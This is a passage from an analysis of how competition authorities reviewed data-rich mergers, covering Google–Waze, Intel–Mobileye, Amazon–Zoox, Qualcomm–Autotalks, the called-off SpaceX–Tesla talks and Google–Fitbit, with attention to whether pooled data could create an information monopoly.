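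The OFT accepted that the loop could exist, then asked whether Waze was big enough for it to take hold. Waze needed a minimum number of users in a country to give a good picture of rush-hour traffic on the main roads. The OFT concluded that Waze had not reached the scale in the UK at which it would enjoy "significant and insuperable network effects". A link with Facebook or a deal to pre-install the app on phones might have helped Waze grow faster, but the OFT found it uncertain that either would have changed Waze's position much.

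It also thought other firms could copy the method. OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, already relied on its users, and Google did so to a lesser extent. Several rivals disagreed, saying that Waze's drivers felt they were building something together and that a newcomer would struggle to create such a community.

On 11 November 2013 the OFT decided not to send the deal for an in-depth investigation. At that stage it had to refer a merger if harm was a realistic possibility, so it must have found the case weak. Apart from Waze's small size, its main reason was competition from Apple Maps, which came with every iPhone and so had many users to supply live traffic data. The OFT expected less competition from TomTom and Garmin, which had excellent maps but few users on phones.

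That reasoning treats access to users' data as a large part of what makes a map app competitive, but the OFT applied it only to Waze and Google's rivals. When some competitors complained that Waze held a rich source of scarce location data, the OFT again pointed to Waze's limited UK presence and to Apple. It did not work out what Waze's reports would add to Google Maps.

Waze's data probably added little to Google's in the UK, for the same reason that Waze was a weak rival there. The loss to other app makers may have been more serious. Small developers can gain much more from the same data than a market leader can, and Waze was a possible partner for any of them. They could license maps from TomTom or Nokia, or use OpenStreetMap's for free, but live reports from drivers were harder to find. In de Cornière and Taylor's model of data-driven mergers, the outcome depends heavily on whether the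 target could have traded its data without a merger. The OFT redacted the words that describe what Waze did with its map data, so outsiders cannot tell whether Waze could have done so.

The decision also covers only the UK. In the United States, where Waze's maps were better, the FTC contacted Google soon after the deal, according to press reports that Mobile World Live cited that summer. Observers thought the agency was unlikely to try to undo the purchase without evidence of significant harm, and it never challenged the deal.

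Six years later, the CMA asked the Italian economic consultancy Lear to review how its predecessors had handled digital mergers. *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets* (Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues, 2019) examined Google–Waze and four other deals, including Facebook's purchase of Instagram. For each deal, it assessed the authority's analysis and what happened in the market afterwards.

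They found fault with all of the analyses but stressed that hindsight made the faults visible. Simmons & Simmons' *CMA publishes digital merger retrospective and calls for views* lists an incomplete analysis of online advertising as one gap in the Waze and Instagram reviews. This gap matters for the data argument because Waze's users paid nothing, so a buyer could profit from knowing where they drove by selling better-targeted advertisements, even if Google Maps improved very little. The OFT noted that both companies sold advertising in their apps, but nearly all of its analysis was about the apps' users.

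According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Lear team found no clear harm to competition from the deals it studied and pointed to some significant benefits. In *Call For Information* (2019), Google quoted the CMA's chief executive, Andrea Coscelli, who had said that the evidence did not reveal "some fatal flaw or gap" in UK merger control, a conclusion in which Google had an obvious interest.

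How reassuring this is depends on the counterfactual, and the Lear team had the same difficulty as the OFT. It could observe how navigation apps developed under Google's ownership of Waze, but not how they would have developed if Waze had stayed independent or joined forces with Apple or Facebook. Buyers often acquire such companies before there is much of a record to judge them by. In a related paper, Argentesi and the same group found that nearly 60% of the targets they studied were four years old or younger when they were bought.

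### Intel and Mobileye

Mobileye, also Israeli, supplies carmakers with chips and software that interpret camera images so a car can warn its driver or brake. Intel paid $15.3 billion for it, according to Globes' *Intel completes $15.3b acquisition of Mobileye*, about sixteen times what Google had paid for Waze. Intel (2017) announced on 8 August 2017 that it had completed its offer for the shares, and said that Mobileye's computer vision would complement its own high-performance computing.

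Intel's purchase of Mobileye also gave it a way to map roads using data from customers' cars. Mobileye's software identifies lane markings, signs and other landmarks as a car passes them and sends a short description to a central system. That system combines descriptions from many cars into a detailed map, which self-driving software can use to determine a car's exact position.

This avoids the upload problem that large fleets face. Mobileye puts the traffic at about 10 kilobytes per kilometre, so an hour at 100 km/h produces about one megabyte, compared with Jones Day's figure of 25 gigabytes for everything some cars generate. However, the data leaves out most of the scene. A list of landmarks can help keep a map current, but unlike video, it can't be used to train a driving model on how a cyclist behaves at a junction.

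Mobileye also depended on carmakers for the data. BMW and Volkswagen had agreed early in 2017 to contribute data from their cars. A large carmaker, unlike an individual Waze user, can bargain over the terms of such an agreement or refuse to renew it.

The reviews went quickly. Intel announced that the American waiting period had ended on 9 June 2017, which left the parties free to close under US merger law. Germany's Federal Cartel Office approved the purchase without conditions on 6 July, according to Intel's filing with the US securities regulator. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission followed on 31 July, and Intel then said it had met the antitrust condition for the deal. The German review implies that the purchase had no EU dimension, despite its price, because the European Commission would normally have handled it otherwise.

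None of these authorities published a theory of harm based on Mobileye's maps. Agencies give no explanation when a waiting period expires, so officials may have considered the road data and seen no problem, or they may never have discussed it.

There were decent reasons to see no problem with Intel's purchase of Mobileye, since Intel made processors and had no large store of driving data to combine with Mobileye's. A worried authority would have done better to look at supply. Carmakers that wanted Mobileye's vision software might have had to take Intel's processors with it, or rival chipmakers might have found it harder to work with Mobileye. An authority could examine these foreclosure concerns without estimating the value of map data.

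Intel took Mobileye public again in October 2022 but kept control of it. The share sale valued the company at about $17 billion, only slightly more than Intel had paid five years earlier. Investors would presumably have paid more if they had thought Mobileye's mapping data gave it an insurmountable lead. The valuation is only a rough guide to their view of the data, because technology shares had fallen sharply that year and investors were pricing the whole business. But Waymo, which had gathered its own data, went on to run the largest driverless fleet in America.

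### Amazon and Zoox

Amazon announced its purchase of Zoox, a Californian robotaxi developer, on 26 June 2020. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put at more than $1.2 billion. Zoox was designing both the driving software and the vehicle itself, a small carriage with facing seats and no steering wheel. Amazon got the design, the engineers and the recordings made by Zoox's small fleet of test cars.

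No competition authority is known to have objected to the deal or opened an in-depth investigation, but the US agencies may have reviewed it confidentially. At the reported price, the parties would have had to notify them unless an exemption applied, and US law keeps such filings confidential. If the agencies take no action before the waiting period ends, the public may never learn of the review. In the EU, a company with hardly any sales would have been far below the turnover thresholds.

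A case based on data pooling would have been difficult to make in any event, because Amazon ran no robotaxis and Zoox had driven far fewer miles than Waymo. Zoox was also short of money and had cut staff in the spring of 2020, though investors had valued it at $3.2 billion in 2018. Without Amazon, it would probably have found another buyer or become much smaller. Amazon paid for years of further development, which arguably preserved a competitor to Waymo.

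An authority could also have examined two concerns that did not depend on how much data Zoox had. First, Amazon had invested in Aurora, another self-driving developer, in 2019, so after buying Zoox it would own one competitor and part of a second. Second, Amazon sold cloud computing to companies working on self-driving and might have been able to see their secrets. Cloud providers do not normally read their customers' files, and contracts forbid it, so to pursue this concern an authority would have needed evidence that Amazon could get at something useful.

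Zoox took five more years to open a public service. It began offering free rides in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November. The rides were free partly because Zoox's vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals and so do not meet federal safety standards, and the company needed an exemption before it could charge. Amazon's money and computing power had kept Zoox competing, but Zoox still trailed Waymo, which was by then selling rides in several cities.

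### Qualcomm and Autotalks

The Autotalks deal met far more resistance than the other three, although Autotalks was the smallest business. Qualcomm, the American chipmaker, announced on 8 May 2023 that it would buy the Israeli company, whose global sales in 2022 were at most €10 million. The European Commission's *Case M.11212* (2023) values the deal at €350–450 million, at least 35 times those sales. CTech's *EU regulators cast doubt over Qualcomm’s $350-400 million acquisition of Autotalks* gives the price in dollars.

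Autotalks designs chips for vehicle-to-everything communication, or V2X. A car with V2X exchanges short radio messages with other cars and with roadside equipment up to 1.5 or 2 kilometres away. Cameras and lidar can't see through a lorry, but a V2X car can receive a message that the vehicle ahead of the lorry has braked. The industry expects the technology to develop in three steps: cars first warn their drivers, then also share what their sensors have detected and can brake in response, and finally coordinate manoeuvres such as merging.

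Cars can exchange messages over two competing radio standards: DSRC, derived from Wi-Fi, and C-V2X, derived from mobile-phone technology. A car with only one cannot communicate with a car that has only the other. Autotalks was the only established supplier whose chips could use both at once.

#### How the deal reached Brussels

With sales that small, the purchase had no EU dimension. Article 22 of the EU merger regulation lets member states refer a deal to the Commission, and in June 2023 the Commission wrote to them inviting referrals. Belgium and six others made requests on 12 July, and eight more countries joined them. On 17 August the Commission agreed to examine the deal.

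That document was a decision to open a case, so its findings are preliminary. The Commission only had to show a real risk of significant harm, and Qualcomm had not yet had a chance to respond to a full investigation.

#### What the Commission objected to

The Commission's main concern was that Qualcomm and Autotalks competed directly with each other. It counted five suppliers worldwide with V2X chips ready for production: Qualcomm, Autotalks, the Dutch firm NXP and the Chinese firms Huawei and Morningcore. The two Chinese firms had never won a contract in Europe, so the merger would reduce the number of suppliers there from three to two. Qualcomm and Autotalks had also bid against each other for what was then the largest V2X contract ever tendered.

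Qualcomm replied that hardly any cars used the technology, estimating that under 0.5% of Europe's 250 million vehicles had it, almost all with NXP's chips. The Commission considered future market shares instead, and could draw on Qualcomm's own forecasts. Qualcomm expected that, without the merger, it would have 20–30% of the world's installed V2X chips in 2027 and Autotalks would have 50–60%.

Its next objection concerned the radio standards. Qualcomm's V2X business used C-V2X, while NXP sold only DSRC. After the merger, Qualcomm could keep DSRC in Autotalks' chips for basic warnings but not for more advanced functions. As Autotalks' chips spread, cars with NXP's chips would be cut off from those functions, and carmakers would have a reason to drop NXP. Qualcomm could therefore foreclose NXP by limiting compatibility, without refusing to sell.

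Qualcomm could also have tied V2X chips to its telematics chips, which connect a car to the mobile network. One market participant put Qualcomm's share of telematics chips at 85–98%. MediaTek, a competitor in telematics, had been working with Autotalks to offer carmakers a complete package, and could have lost that partner in the merger. The Commission had the same concern about the radio components that amplify V2X signals.

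Finally, the Commission feared that two close competitors would innovate less after merging. New entrants were unlikely to make up for this soon. According to one firm the Commission consulted, developing a competing C-V2X chip would take at least five years, and carmakers would need another three to approve it.

A data advantage was not among these harms, although the Commission's guidance on referrals expressly lists data among the assets that can make a target with low sales worth reviewing. The Commission justified the Autotalks referral on other grounds from the same guidance, including the company's innovation and the high price. This was probably the right choice, because V2X messages pass directly from one vehicle to another, and designing the chip does not give a company a copy of them. Autotalks had valuable engineering and contracts, but no store of driving data.

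The Commission might have said more about confidential information. MediaTek and the carmakers had presumably shared product plans with Autotalks, and Qualcomm would now have those plans. The Commission treated the MediaTek partnership only as evidence that carmakers like to buy a complete package. Regulators were much more concerned about rivals' confidential information when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm, a case that also involved chips for driver assistance.

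#### Abandoned, then completed

The deal then ran into three more problems. The dates below come from the Commission's account, the CMA's *Qualcomm Incorporated / Autotalks Ltd merger inquiry* (2023) and later reports from China.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2023 | The parties notify the German authority, then withdraw the filing on 19 May |
| 8 May 2023 | Qualcomm announces the deal |
| 17 August 2023 | The European Commission agrees to examine it |
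| 27 February 2024 | The CMA opens its formal inquiry |
| 12 March 2024 | China's SAMR tells Qualcomm to notify the deal and not to proceed |
| 15 and 22 March 2024 | Qualcomm assures the CMA that it has abandoned the deal |
| 25 March 2024 | The CMA closes its case |
| 5 June 2025 | Qualcomm announces that it has bought Autotalks |
| 10 October 2025 | SAMR opens an investigation |

Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of Autotalks before any authority had blocked it, blaming a "lack of regulatory approvals in a timely manner" (Crofts, 2024, *Qualcomm abandons Autotalks deal amid antitrust scrutiny*). The FTC called the outcome a win for car buyers and said its staff had been concerned about V2X chips and related products. Its statement did not mention data either.

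Fourteen months later, Qualcomm bought Autotalks after all (Boyce and Crofts, 2025, *Qualcomm completes Autotalks acquisition a year after global antitrust scrutiny*). CTech's *China investigates Qualcomm over Israeli Autotalks deal* puts the price at $100 million, about a quarter of the original figure.

The Commission had taken the case in 2023 under a 2022 judgment by the EU's General Court, which let it accept referrals from countries that could not review a deal themselves. In September 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment, which concerned the gene-sequencing company Illumina. After that, the Commission could accept a referral only from a member state whose own law covered the deal. In the United States, a $100 million purchase was below the 2025 reporting threshold of $126.4 million. The competitive overlap may not have changed much, but the lower price and the court's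 ruling made the deal easier to close.

In 2023 the parties had claimed that Autotalks would be forced out of the market without the merger, and the Commission found hardly any evidence for this. Autotalks did survive another year, which supports the Commission's view. But a company whose price fell by about three quarters in two years was probably not on course for more than half the world market. Perhaps carmakers adopted V2X more slowly than Qualcomm had forecast, or perhaps the review itself did some of the damage by making customers hesitate to commit to a supplier whose future was in doubt.

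China was the exception. SAMR had used its call-in power in March 2024 because it had evidence that the merger could harm competition, even though the deal fell below the usual thresholds, according to Xinhua's *China's top market regulator says probe into Qualcomm a routine law enforcement* (2025). On 12 October 2025, SAMR said that Qualcomm had acknowledged closing the deal without Chinese approval, according to Caixin's *Qualcomm Admits Closing Autotalks Deal Without Approval as China Opens Antitrust Probe* (2025).

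The charge was therefore that Qualcomm had skipped a review. Chinese law caps the fine for this at five million yuan unless the merger harmed or might harm competition, in which case the fine can reach 10% of the previous year's sales and the company can be ordered to undo the deal. SAMR called the investigation routine, while CTech linked it to the chip dispute between Washington and Beijing, in which China had made a similar accusation against Nvidia a month earlier. Politics seems to have influenced the case, since the White House announced on 1 November 2025 that China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce.

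### Whether anyone tested the data argument

Only the OFT discussed a data feedback loop in a published decision, and it asked whether the loop would make Waze a serious rival to Google. Critics feared instead that Waze's data would make Google impossible for rivals to catch. The OFT's finding that Waze was small in the UK also partly addresses that fear, but only for the UK in 2013, so the decision is not a rejection of the information-monopoly concern.

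There is no public reasoning on either side for Mobileye and Zoox. In the Autotalks case, the Commission had a detailed file and a legal basis for considering data, and it based its objections on chips, compatibility and tying. These were easier to support with tender results and internal forecasts than a claim about the future value of a dataset.

The buyers' later performance provides little evidence for the critics' view. Intel and Amazon did not gain a lead in self-driving, and Qualcomm has owned Autotalks for too short a time to tell. Google has stayed strong in navigation, but it was already the UK leader before it bought Waze, and nobody has separated the effect of Waze's data from the effect of putting Google Maps on Android phones.

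Still, the Intel and Amazon purchases are poor tests of the pooling argument, because neither buyer had much driving data to combine with the target's. Google did have such data, so its purchase of Waze comes closest to the case that critics describe. The OFT examined that purchase only after the pooling had begun.

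## SpaceX, xAI and Tesla: the merger that was called off

Google, Intel, Amazon and Qualcomm each bought a company run by somebody else. SpaceX and Tesla, which discussed a merger in late 2026, already shared a chief executive, Elon Musk, and several projects. Such companies may be able to share data without merging, so it is less obvious what a merger would add.

### How Musk's companies combined

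Musk founded xAI in 2023 to build a chatbot called Grok. On 28 March 2025 xAI bought X, the social network formerly known as Twitter, and paid in shares. Musk valued X at $33 billion after subtracting its debts.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite-internet company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*. Musk's main argument for the deal, in a memo quoted by Mogensen in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, was that power supplies on Earth could not meet AI's needs, and he proposed putting data centres in orbit. xAI also needed money. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reported that it had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

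SpaceX listed its shares in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for the listing, gave an expected price of $135 a share, or about $1.77 trillion for the whole company. It also showed that Musk would keep about 82% of the votes.

Two trading days after the listing, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool, for $60 billion in shares. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Pounces on $60 Billion Cursor Takeover Days After IPO* (2026) described the purchase as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, whose coding tools were selling much better than xAI's. SpaceX had held an option to buy Cursor since April, and dropping it would have cost $10 billion in fees. The purchase closed on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

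### What review these deals received

The purchases of X and xAI may have gone through without any merger review. US rules exempt mergers between companies that the same person controls. In a legal commentary, Patel suggests that SpaceX and xAI could have used this exemption to close without filing, but doesn't establish that they did. The prospectus gives the idea some support by describing both purchases as transactions between companies under common control, but that is an accounting description, and the merger rules have their own test. EU merger law normally applies only when control of a company changes, so it probably would not have covered these purchases either.

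Tesla did have to file for a far smaller deal, the exchange of its $2 billion investment in xAI for SpaceX shares. Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that FTC filings dated 11 March list Tesla as the buyer and Musk as the seller. Munene's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Equity After FTC Clearance* reports that the waiting period ended early. Tesla received nearly 19 million shares, or about 0.15% of SpaceX. The US agencies therefore could examine a $2 billion stake, but perhaps not a purchase worth 125 times as much.

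This odd result probably arises because US rules generally treat a person as controlling a company only if they hold at least half of the votes. Musk holds far fewer than that at Tesla, so a full merger between Tesla and SpaceX would almost certainly have needed a US filing.

The exemption makes sense if the common owner could already make the two companies act as one. It is harder to justify when the companies also have outside shareholders, whose interests may have limited what the owner could do before the merger.

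Cursor was an outside company, so the common-control exemption did not apply. In August, SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Platform* (2026) reported that SpaceX was completing the regulatory steps. The deal closed 59 days after it was signed. In-depth US investigations have recently averaged more than eleven months, so this deal probably did not face one. No authority is known to have objected.

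### The talks with Tesla

In October, Musk said that merging SpaceX with Tesla was "a good idea", but that as "a conflicted party" he could not take part in the discussions. Each company's board gave the matter to a special committee of directors. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reports that SpaceX said its committee would evaluate a combination, while Tesla said its committee would explore "deepening Tesla's relationship" with SpaceX.

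By the end of November a deal seemed close. Dina (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger may need a 20% premium and EU and China clearance*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies could agree an all-share merger before the end of the year. It would have been the largest merger ever. Tesla's shares were trading at about $400, and investors and advisers thought its shareholders would want at least 20% more, or $480. Stuart Pearson, an analyst at Oxcap, valued the shares at only $180.

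On 7 December both companies announced that the talks were over. Tesla said in its filing with the US securities regulator that the committees had failed to agree on terms, including valuation, and SpaceX cited "price and other terms" in its filing. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX won't merge after failing to agree to terms* that Tesla's shares opened more than 12% lower that day and SpaceX's 2.6% lower. Investors had presumably expected SpaceX to pay a good price.

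The talks ended before the companies had agreed on a merger for any competition authority to rule on. Neither filing gave regulators as the reason, though "other terms" could include a disagreement over who would bear the cost if a regulator objected. Berkowitz also cautions that the announcement could be a negotiating move, since Musk controls both companies.

### What information each business holds

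After the Cursor purchase, SpaceX held four of the five main kinds of information in this group of companies, and Tesla held the other.

| Information | Company | Could it improve a driving system? | Could it improve another AI model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving video | Tesla | Yes, directly | Yes, especially models for robots or for predicting how a scene will unfold |
| Posts on X | SpaceX | Very little, apart from reports of crashes or closed roads | Yes, for recent events and everyday language |
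| Satellite-internet traffic | SpaceX | Very little | Probably not much, because most of it is encrypted |
| Conversations with Grok | SpaceX | Slightly, for spoken requests in the car | Yes, because users' corrections show where a chatbot fails |
| Programmers' code and prompts | SpaceX | Only indirectly, by helping engineers write software | Yes, for models that write code |

Tesla's video is the only information that bears directly on driving. SpaceX had no driving data to add to it, so the merger would not have created the pooled driving dataset that critics of robotaxi deals fear. Any new value from the data would have come from using Tesla's video to help train SpaceX's AI models.

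The law limits that use. Tesla asks owners for permission before it collects clips from their cars' cameras to develop its software. Owners who agree to this have not necessarily agreed to let the clips train a chatbot. European privacy law requires a lawful basis for the new use and makes no general exception for companies in the same group. China restricts the export of data that cars collect there, and Tesla has stored its Chinese cars' data in the country since 2021. A merger would not have removed any of these restrictions.

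X users were making about 350 million posts a day at the time of the prospectus. X's terms of service allow the company to train AI models on these posts, but European law limits this. In 2024 Ireland's data-protection regulator took X to court for using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop using the disputed posts.

The terms that X sets for other companies matter more to the information-monopoly concern. In June 2025, just over two months after xAI bought it, X changed its developer agreement to bar outsiders from training large AI models on its posts. X could have done this as an independent company, but it would have had more reason to sell the data to several developers. The timing fits the worry that an acquisition takes useful data off the market.

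xAI's purchase of X did not necessarily hurt rivals badly. SpaceX told investors that X was "a foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI business. Yet nearly fifteen months after buying X, xAI was still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Access to X's posts may well make Grok better at discussing the day's news, but it clearly did not make up for whatever xAI lacked in coding.

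Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet service, had about 10.3 million subscribers in March 2026. Encryption hides the content of most of their traffic, and American and European laws on private communications restrict what an internet provider may read. A provider can still see how much data a customer sends, and when. If a rival robotaxi fleet connected its cars through Starlink, this information could hint at the rival's secrets, such as where it was expanding.

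About 117 million people used Grok's features in March. Users can opt out of xAI training on their conversations, and those who don't may have shared personal matters that privacy law protects.

### Cursor and the argument from programmers' data

In the Cursor deal, the buyer itself made the clearest argument about the value of data. SpaceX said in its prospectus that coding tools produce "context-rich, verifiable data", including prompts, repeated attempts and decisions about how to structure software, and that it expected this data to improve Grok. The reasoning is sound, though limited. When a programmer rejects a suggestion and then fixes it by hand, the data includes both the mistake and the correction, and a computer can often check whether the corrected code works.

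Contracts limit how much of this SpaceX can use. Cursor offered customers a privacy mode that kept their code out of training, and companies with valuable code had good reason to turn it on. Cursor also relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, even though it competed with both companies (WTOP, 2026). Many of its logs therefore contain those models' answers, and both companies' terms restrict the use of their output to build competing AI.

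Cursor also raises the other two versions of the concern, foreclosure and access to rivals' secrets. It was a sales channel for Anthropic and OpenAI, so its new owner could steer programmers to Grok. But programmers can buy Claude Code from Anthropic or Codex from OpenAI directly, and many would leave if Cursor stopped offering the best models. Foreclosure therefore looks unpromising unless Grok is already about as good as its rivals. The concern about secrets is harder to dismiss because Cursor can see which tasks a supplier's model fails at and how often users switch to another one, which would be useful to a competitor.

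SpaceX can also get information about rivals by renting them computing capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, including about 325,000 Nvidia chips. The agreements leave Anthropic with the rights to its models and data, but the owner of a data centre can usually tell how heavily a tenant is using it, and a sudden rise might reveal that a rival is training a large new model. Amazon's cloud business raised a similar question when Amazon bought Zoox. Anthropic at least knew that SpaceX made Grok when it chose to become a customer.

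### The antitrust questions about Tesla

Public discussion of the Tesla merger was mostly about rockets, satellites and political influence, and hardly touched on data. A former Justice Department official told Gold (2026), in *SpaceX-Tesla merger could face antitrust scrutiny*, that the antitrust risks were real. The official said regulators tend to see vertical mergers as good for competition because they can make supply chains more efficient, but may try to block one that would let the merged company shut out competitors. 新浪财经's *美媒：SpaceX与特斯拉的合并或面临反垄断审查* (2026), a Chinese summary of the official's argument, gives the example that if only Teslas could use Starlink, other makers of electric or self-driving cars might suffer.

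This foreclosure argument, which concerns a channel, looks fairly weak at present. SpaceX describes Starlink as "the sole low-latency network available globally", which would make it hard to replace in remote places. However, robotaxis mostly work in cities with good mobile coverage, and their driving software runs on board. Losing access to Starlink would hurt a rival more if cars on rural roads came to need satellite links. An authority would have to show that this was likely, and that the merged firm would gain enough from foreclosure to outweigh the lost Starlink sales.

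新浪财经 notes that the outcome would also have depended on how willing US enforcers aligned with President Trump were to confront Musk, a major Republican donor. Their willingness would have affected whether anyone brought a case, but not whether the merger would harm competition.

The European Commission and China's SAMR were also likely to examine the merger, according to the Journal's report, because Tesla does a lot of business in both places. Even if the merger met the EU's turnover thresholds, the companies might have argued that Musk already controlled both of them, so the merger would not change who was in control. That would have been hard to prove, because Musk held only a minority of Tesla's votes. Dina considers China the harder review and says that SpaceX's work for the US military could worry Beijing. A promise to share driving data or keep Starlink open would not address that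 security concern.

Texas, where both companies are incorporated, could have delayed the merger. Nathan Johnson, who won the November election for state attorney general, promised "tremendous scrutiny" of any such merger, according to *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (Ehsan, 2026). A 1983 Texas law lets the attorney general demand documents and testimony and ask a court to stop a merger that may substantially reduce competition. But Johnson had not announced an investigation and would not take office until January 2027.

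Ehsan points out that Texas joined the case against the merger of the mobile operators T-Mobile and Sprint in 2019, but those two competed directly, while Tesla and SpaceX mostly do not. Johnson declined to discuss the details of a merger and spoke mainly about power. In 金融界's *德州候任总检察长称将严格审查特斯拉与SpaceX的潜在合并交易* (2026), Johnson says Musk got favourable treatment because of his ties and donations to the Republican Party, but a court applying the 1983 law would want evidence about competition.

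SpaceX's earlier purchase of xAI prompted a different call for an investigation. A commentary on JD Supra argued that the purchase put SpaceX at the centre of a new market for computing in orbit, because only SpaceX combined its own rockets, a working satellite network and an AI developer. SpaceX says it has launched more than 80% of the mass sent to orbit worldwide each year since 2023, so a rival that wanted to run AI in space might need to buy launches from it. This seems a stronger foreclosure argument than the one about cars, but the market barely exists. SpaceX does not expect to begin deploying satellites for AI computing before 2028.

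No competition authority is known to have argued that any of these deals would create an information monopoly. SpaceX came closest to making that argument in its prospectus, where it had an incentive to make its data sound hard to match because it was trying to sell shares. A regulator could still have quoted the prospectus against the company.

### What a merger would have added

Musk said that a merger would let the companies work together more closely on chip design, robotics and software, according to *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion* (Rao and Hoffman, 2026). But they were already collaborating in some of these areas. The Business Times noted in June that they had long shared executives and other resources (*Elon Musk’s next move may be a megamerger of SpaceX and Tesla*, 2026). In March 2026 they announced Terafab, a chip-manufacturing project that Intel later joined. They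 were also developing Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work on a computer.

SpaceX and xAI also bought a combined $650 million or so of goods and services from Tesla in 2025, according to Invezz's *Inside SpaceX's IPO filing* (2026). Most of that was for batteries, but SpaceX also spent $131 million on Cybertrucks, Tesla's pickup trucks. Electrek (2026) reports that SpaceX's purchases from Tesla totaled $4 million the year before.

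These links weaken the claim that a merger would have led to new pooling of data. If Tesla and SpaceX wanted to train a model on driving video, they could have signed a licence without merging. SpaceX and Cursor similarly worked under contract before their own deal closed, with an April agreement under which SpaceX supplied computing power and the two collaborated on improving Grok. Cursor cited Grok 4.6, released two days before the deal closed, as an early example of what they could build together.

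The merger's largest benefit to Tesla would probably have been computing power. Waymo's researchers found that driving models need data and computing power to grow together. Tesla had the video, and SpaceX had about a gigawatt of capacity at its two Colossus data centres. But SpaceX was already renting capacity to Anthropic, so it could have rented some to Tesla without a merger.

Still, Tesla and SpaceX are separate companies, even though they share a chief executive. Tesla's directors have to act in the interests of Tesla's shareholders, most of whose money is not in SpaceX. Those shareholders could sue if the directors gave away valuable driving video. The companies have to negotiate a price, and somebody other than Musk should approve it. Electrek found that the prospectus described Terafab and Macrohard as being in "very early stages", with no financial terms or intellectual-property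 rights settled.

Common leadership can get around such obstacles, but it can also draw objections. In 2024 Musk had Nvidia chips meant for Tesla sent to X and xAI, and said that Tesla had nowhere to install them. Tesla shareholders sued Musk that year, alleging that he had set up xAI as a competitor and diverted Tesla's staff and resources to it.

A merger would have removed most of this conflict, which matters especially for foreclosure. Suppose SpaceX offered Starlink's car service only to Teslas, and this lost SpaceX $100 million a year but earned Tesla an extra $300 million. If the companies were separate, SpaceX's outside shareholders would have grounds to complain unless Tesla compensated SpaceX. A merged company would gain $200 million a year. The merger would therefore have made it easier for Musk to use the satellites and data he already controlled to favour Tesla.

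The merger would also have changed the companies' legal position. Rival companies can break competition law by agreeing to share sensitive information, and US law restricts the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies. These rules matter little between a carmaker and a rocket company, but they could matter where Tesla's AI work overlaps with xAI's. They would no longer apply once both businesses were part of one firm.

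Existing cooperation would also have complicated the companies' defence. Competition authorities generally count an efficiency in a merger's favour only if the parties could not realistically achieve it without merging. If Tesla and SpaceX had argued that the merger would do no harm because they already shared whatever they liked, they could hardly have claimed better AI from shared data as its main benefit. They would have had to show which projects had stalled because the companies were separate, and Terafab's missing terms might have been their best evidence.

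The end of the talks left the existing arrangements in place. Tesla still has its SpaceX shares, and the two companies can still agree to exchange driving video for computing power. Authorities normally could not review that agreement under merger law unless one company bought the other or a business from it. Rival developers could then face much the same combination of video and computing power as they would have after a merger.

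## Google–Fitbit and Amazon–iRobot: data from bodies and homes

In November 2019, Google agreed to buy Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers and smartwatches, for $2.1 billion. The European Commission approved the deal in December 2020 on the condition that Google keep Fitbit's health data away from its advertising business.

Amazon's 2022 agreement to buy iRobot, which makes the Roomba robot vacuum, caused similar alarm because the robots map people's homes. The deal collapsed, but the Commission's formal objection was about Amazon's online store, not the home maps.

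### How the Commission assessed Fitbit

Fitbit's devices recorded users' steps, heart rate and sleep, and could use a paired phone to record where they exercised. Fitbit had been a pioneer, but *Make or Buy Decisions and Data Sharing* (Dubus and Legros, 2026) puts its share of unit sales at only about 5% by the time of the purchase. Google did not yet sell its own watch, so the deal removed little existing competition.

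The European Commission's *Case M.9660* (2020) covers all three versions of the information-monopoly concern.

| Possible harm | Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Google adds Fitbit's data to its advertising data | Concern | Data silo and advertising ban |
| Google adds the data to its search engine | No concern, because queries and clicks matter far more | None |
| Google pools the data to dominate digital health | No concern | None |
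| Google cuts health apps off from Fitbit's data | Concern | Continued free access |
| Google makes rival watches work badly with Android phones | Concern | Equal access to Android's functions |
| Google learns the secrets of apps that connect to Fitbit | No concern | None |

#### Health data and advertising

Google's share of search advertising was above 90% in every European country for which the Commission could calculate it. The Commission examined whether Fitbit's data would make that position even harder to challenge.

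One company that the Commission consulted gave the example of a maker of €500 triathlon suits, which could use Fitbit's data to advertise only to people who seemed to be triathletes. A rival search engine could not offer this targeting, because apparently no maker of wearables supplied its data for advertising. The Commission expected Google's few competitors to weaken further, which would let Google raise its prices or innovate less. Better targeting would help advertisers at first, but the Commission thought the later harm would probably outweigh this benefit.

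Google called the theory an "efficiency offence" because, in its view, the theory treated a better product as a harm. It estimated that the data could improve the targeting of advertisements worth at most 0.5% of its search advertising revenue. Google had also publicly promised not to use Fitbit's health data for advertising, but the Commission did not accept the promise as a safeguard because nothing obliged Google to keep it. Some companies recalled that Google had not kept to what it said when it bought the AI company DeepMind.

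The theory is plausible, but the published evidence for it is thin. Much of it is questionnaire answers, some from companies with an interest in the outcome, and the reasoning includes no estimate of how much targeting would improve or prices would rise. The Commission was also more certain that the data would help with display advertising, such as website banners, than with search advertising, which is where it found Google dominant.

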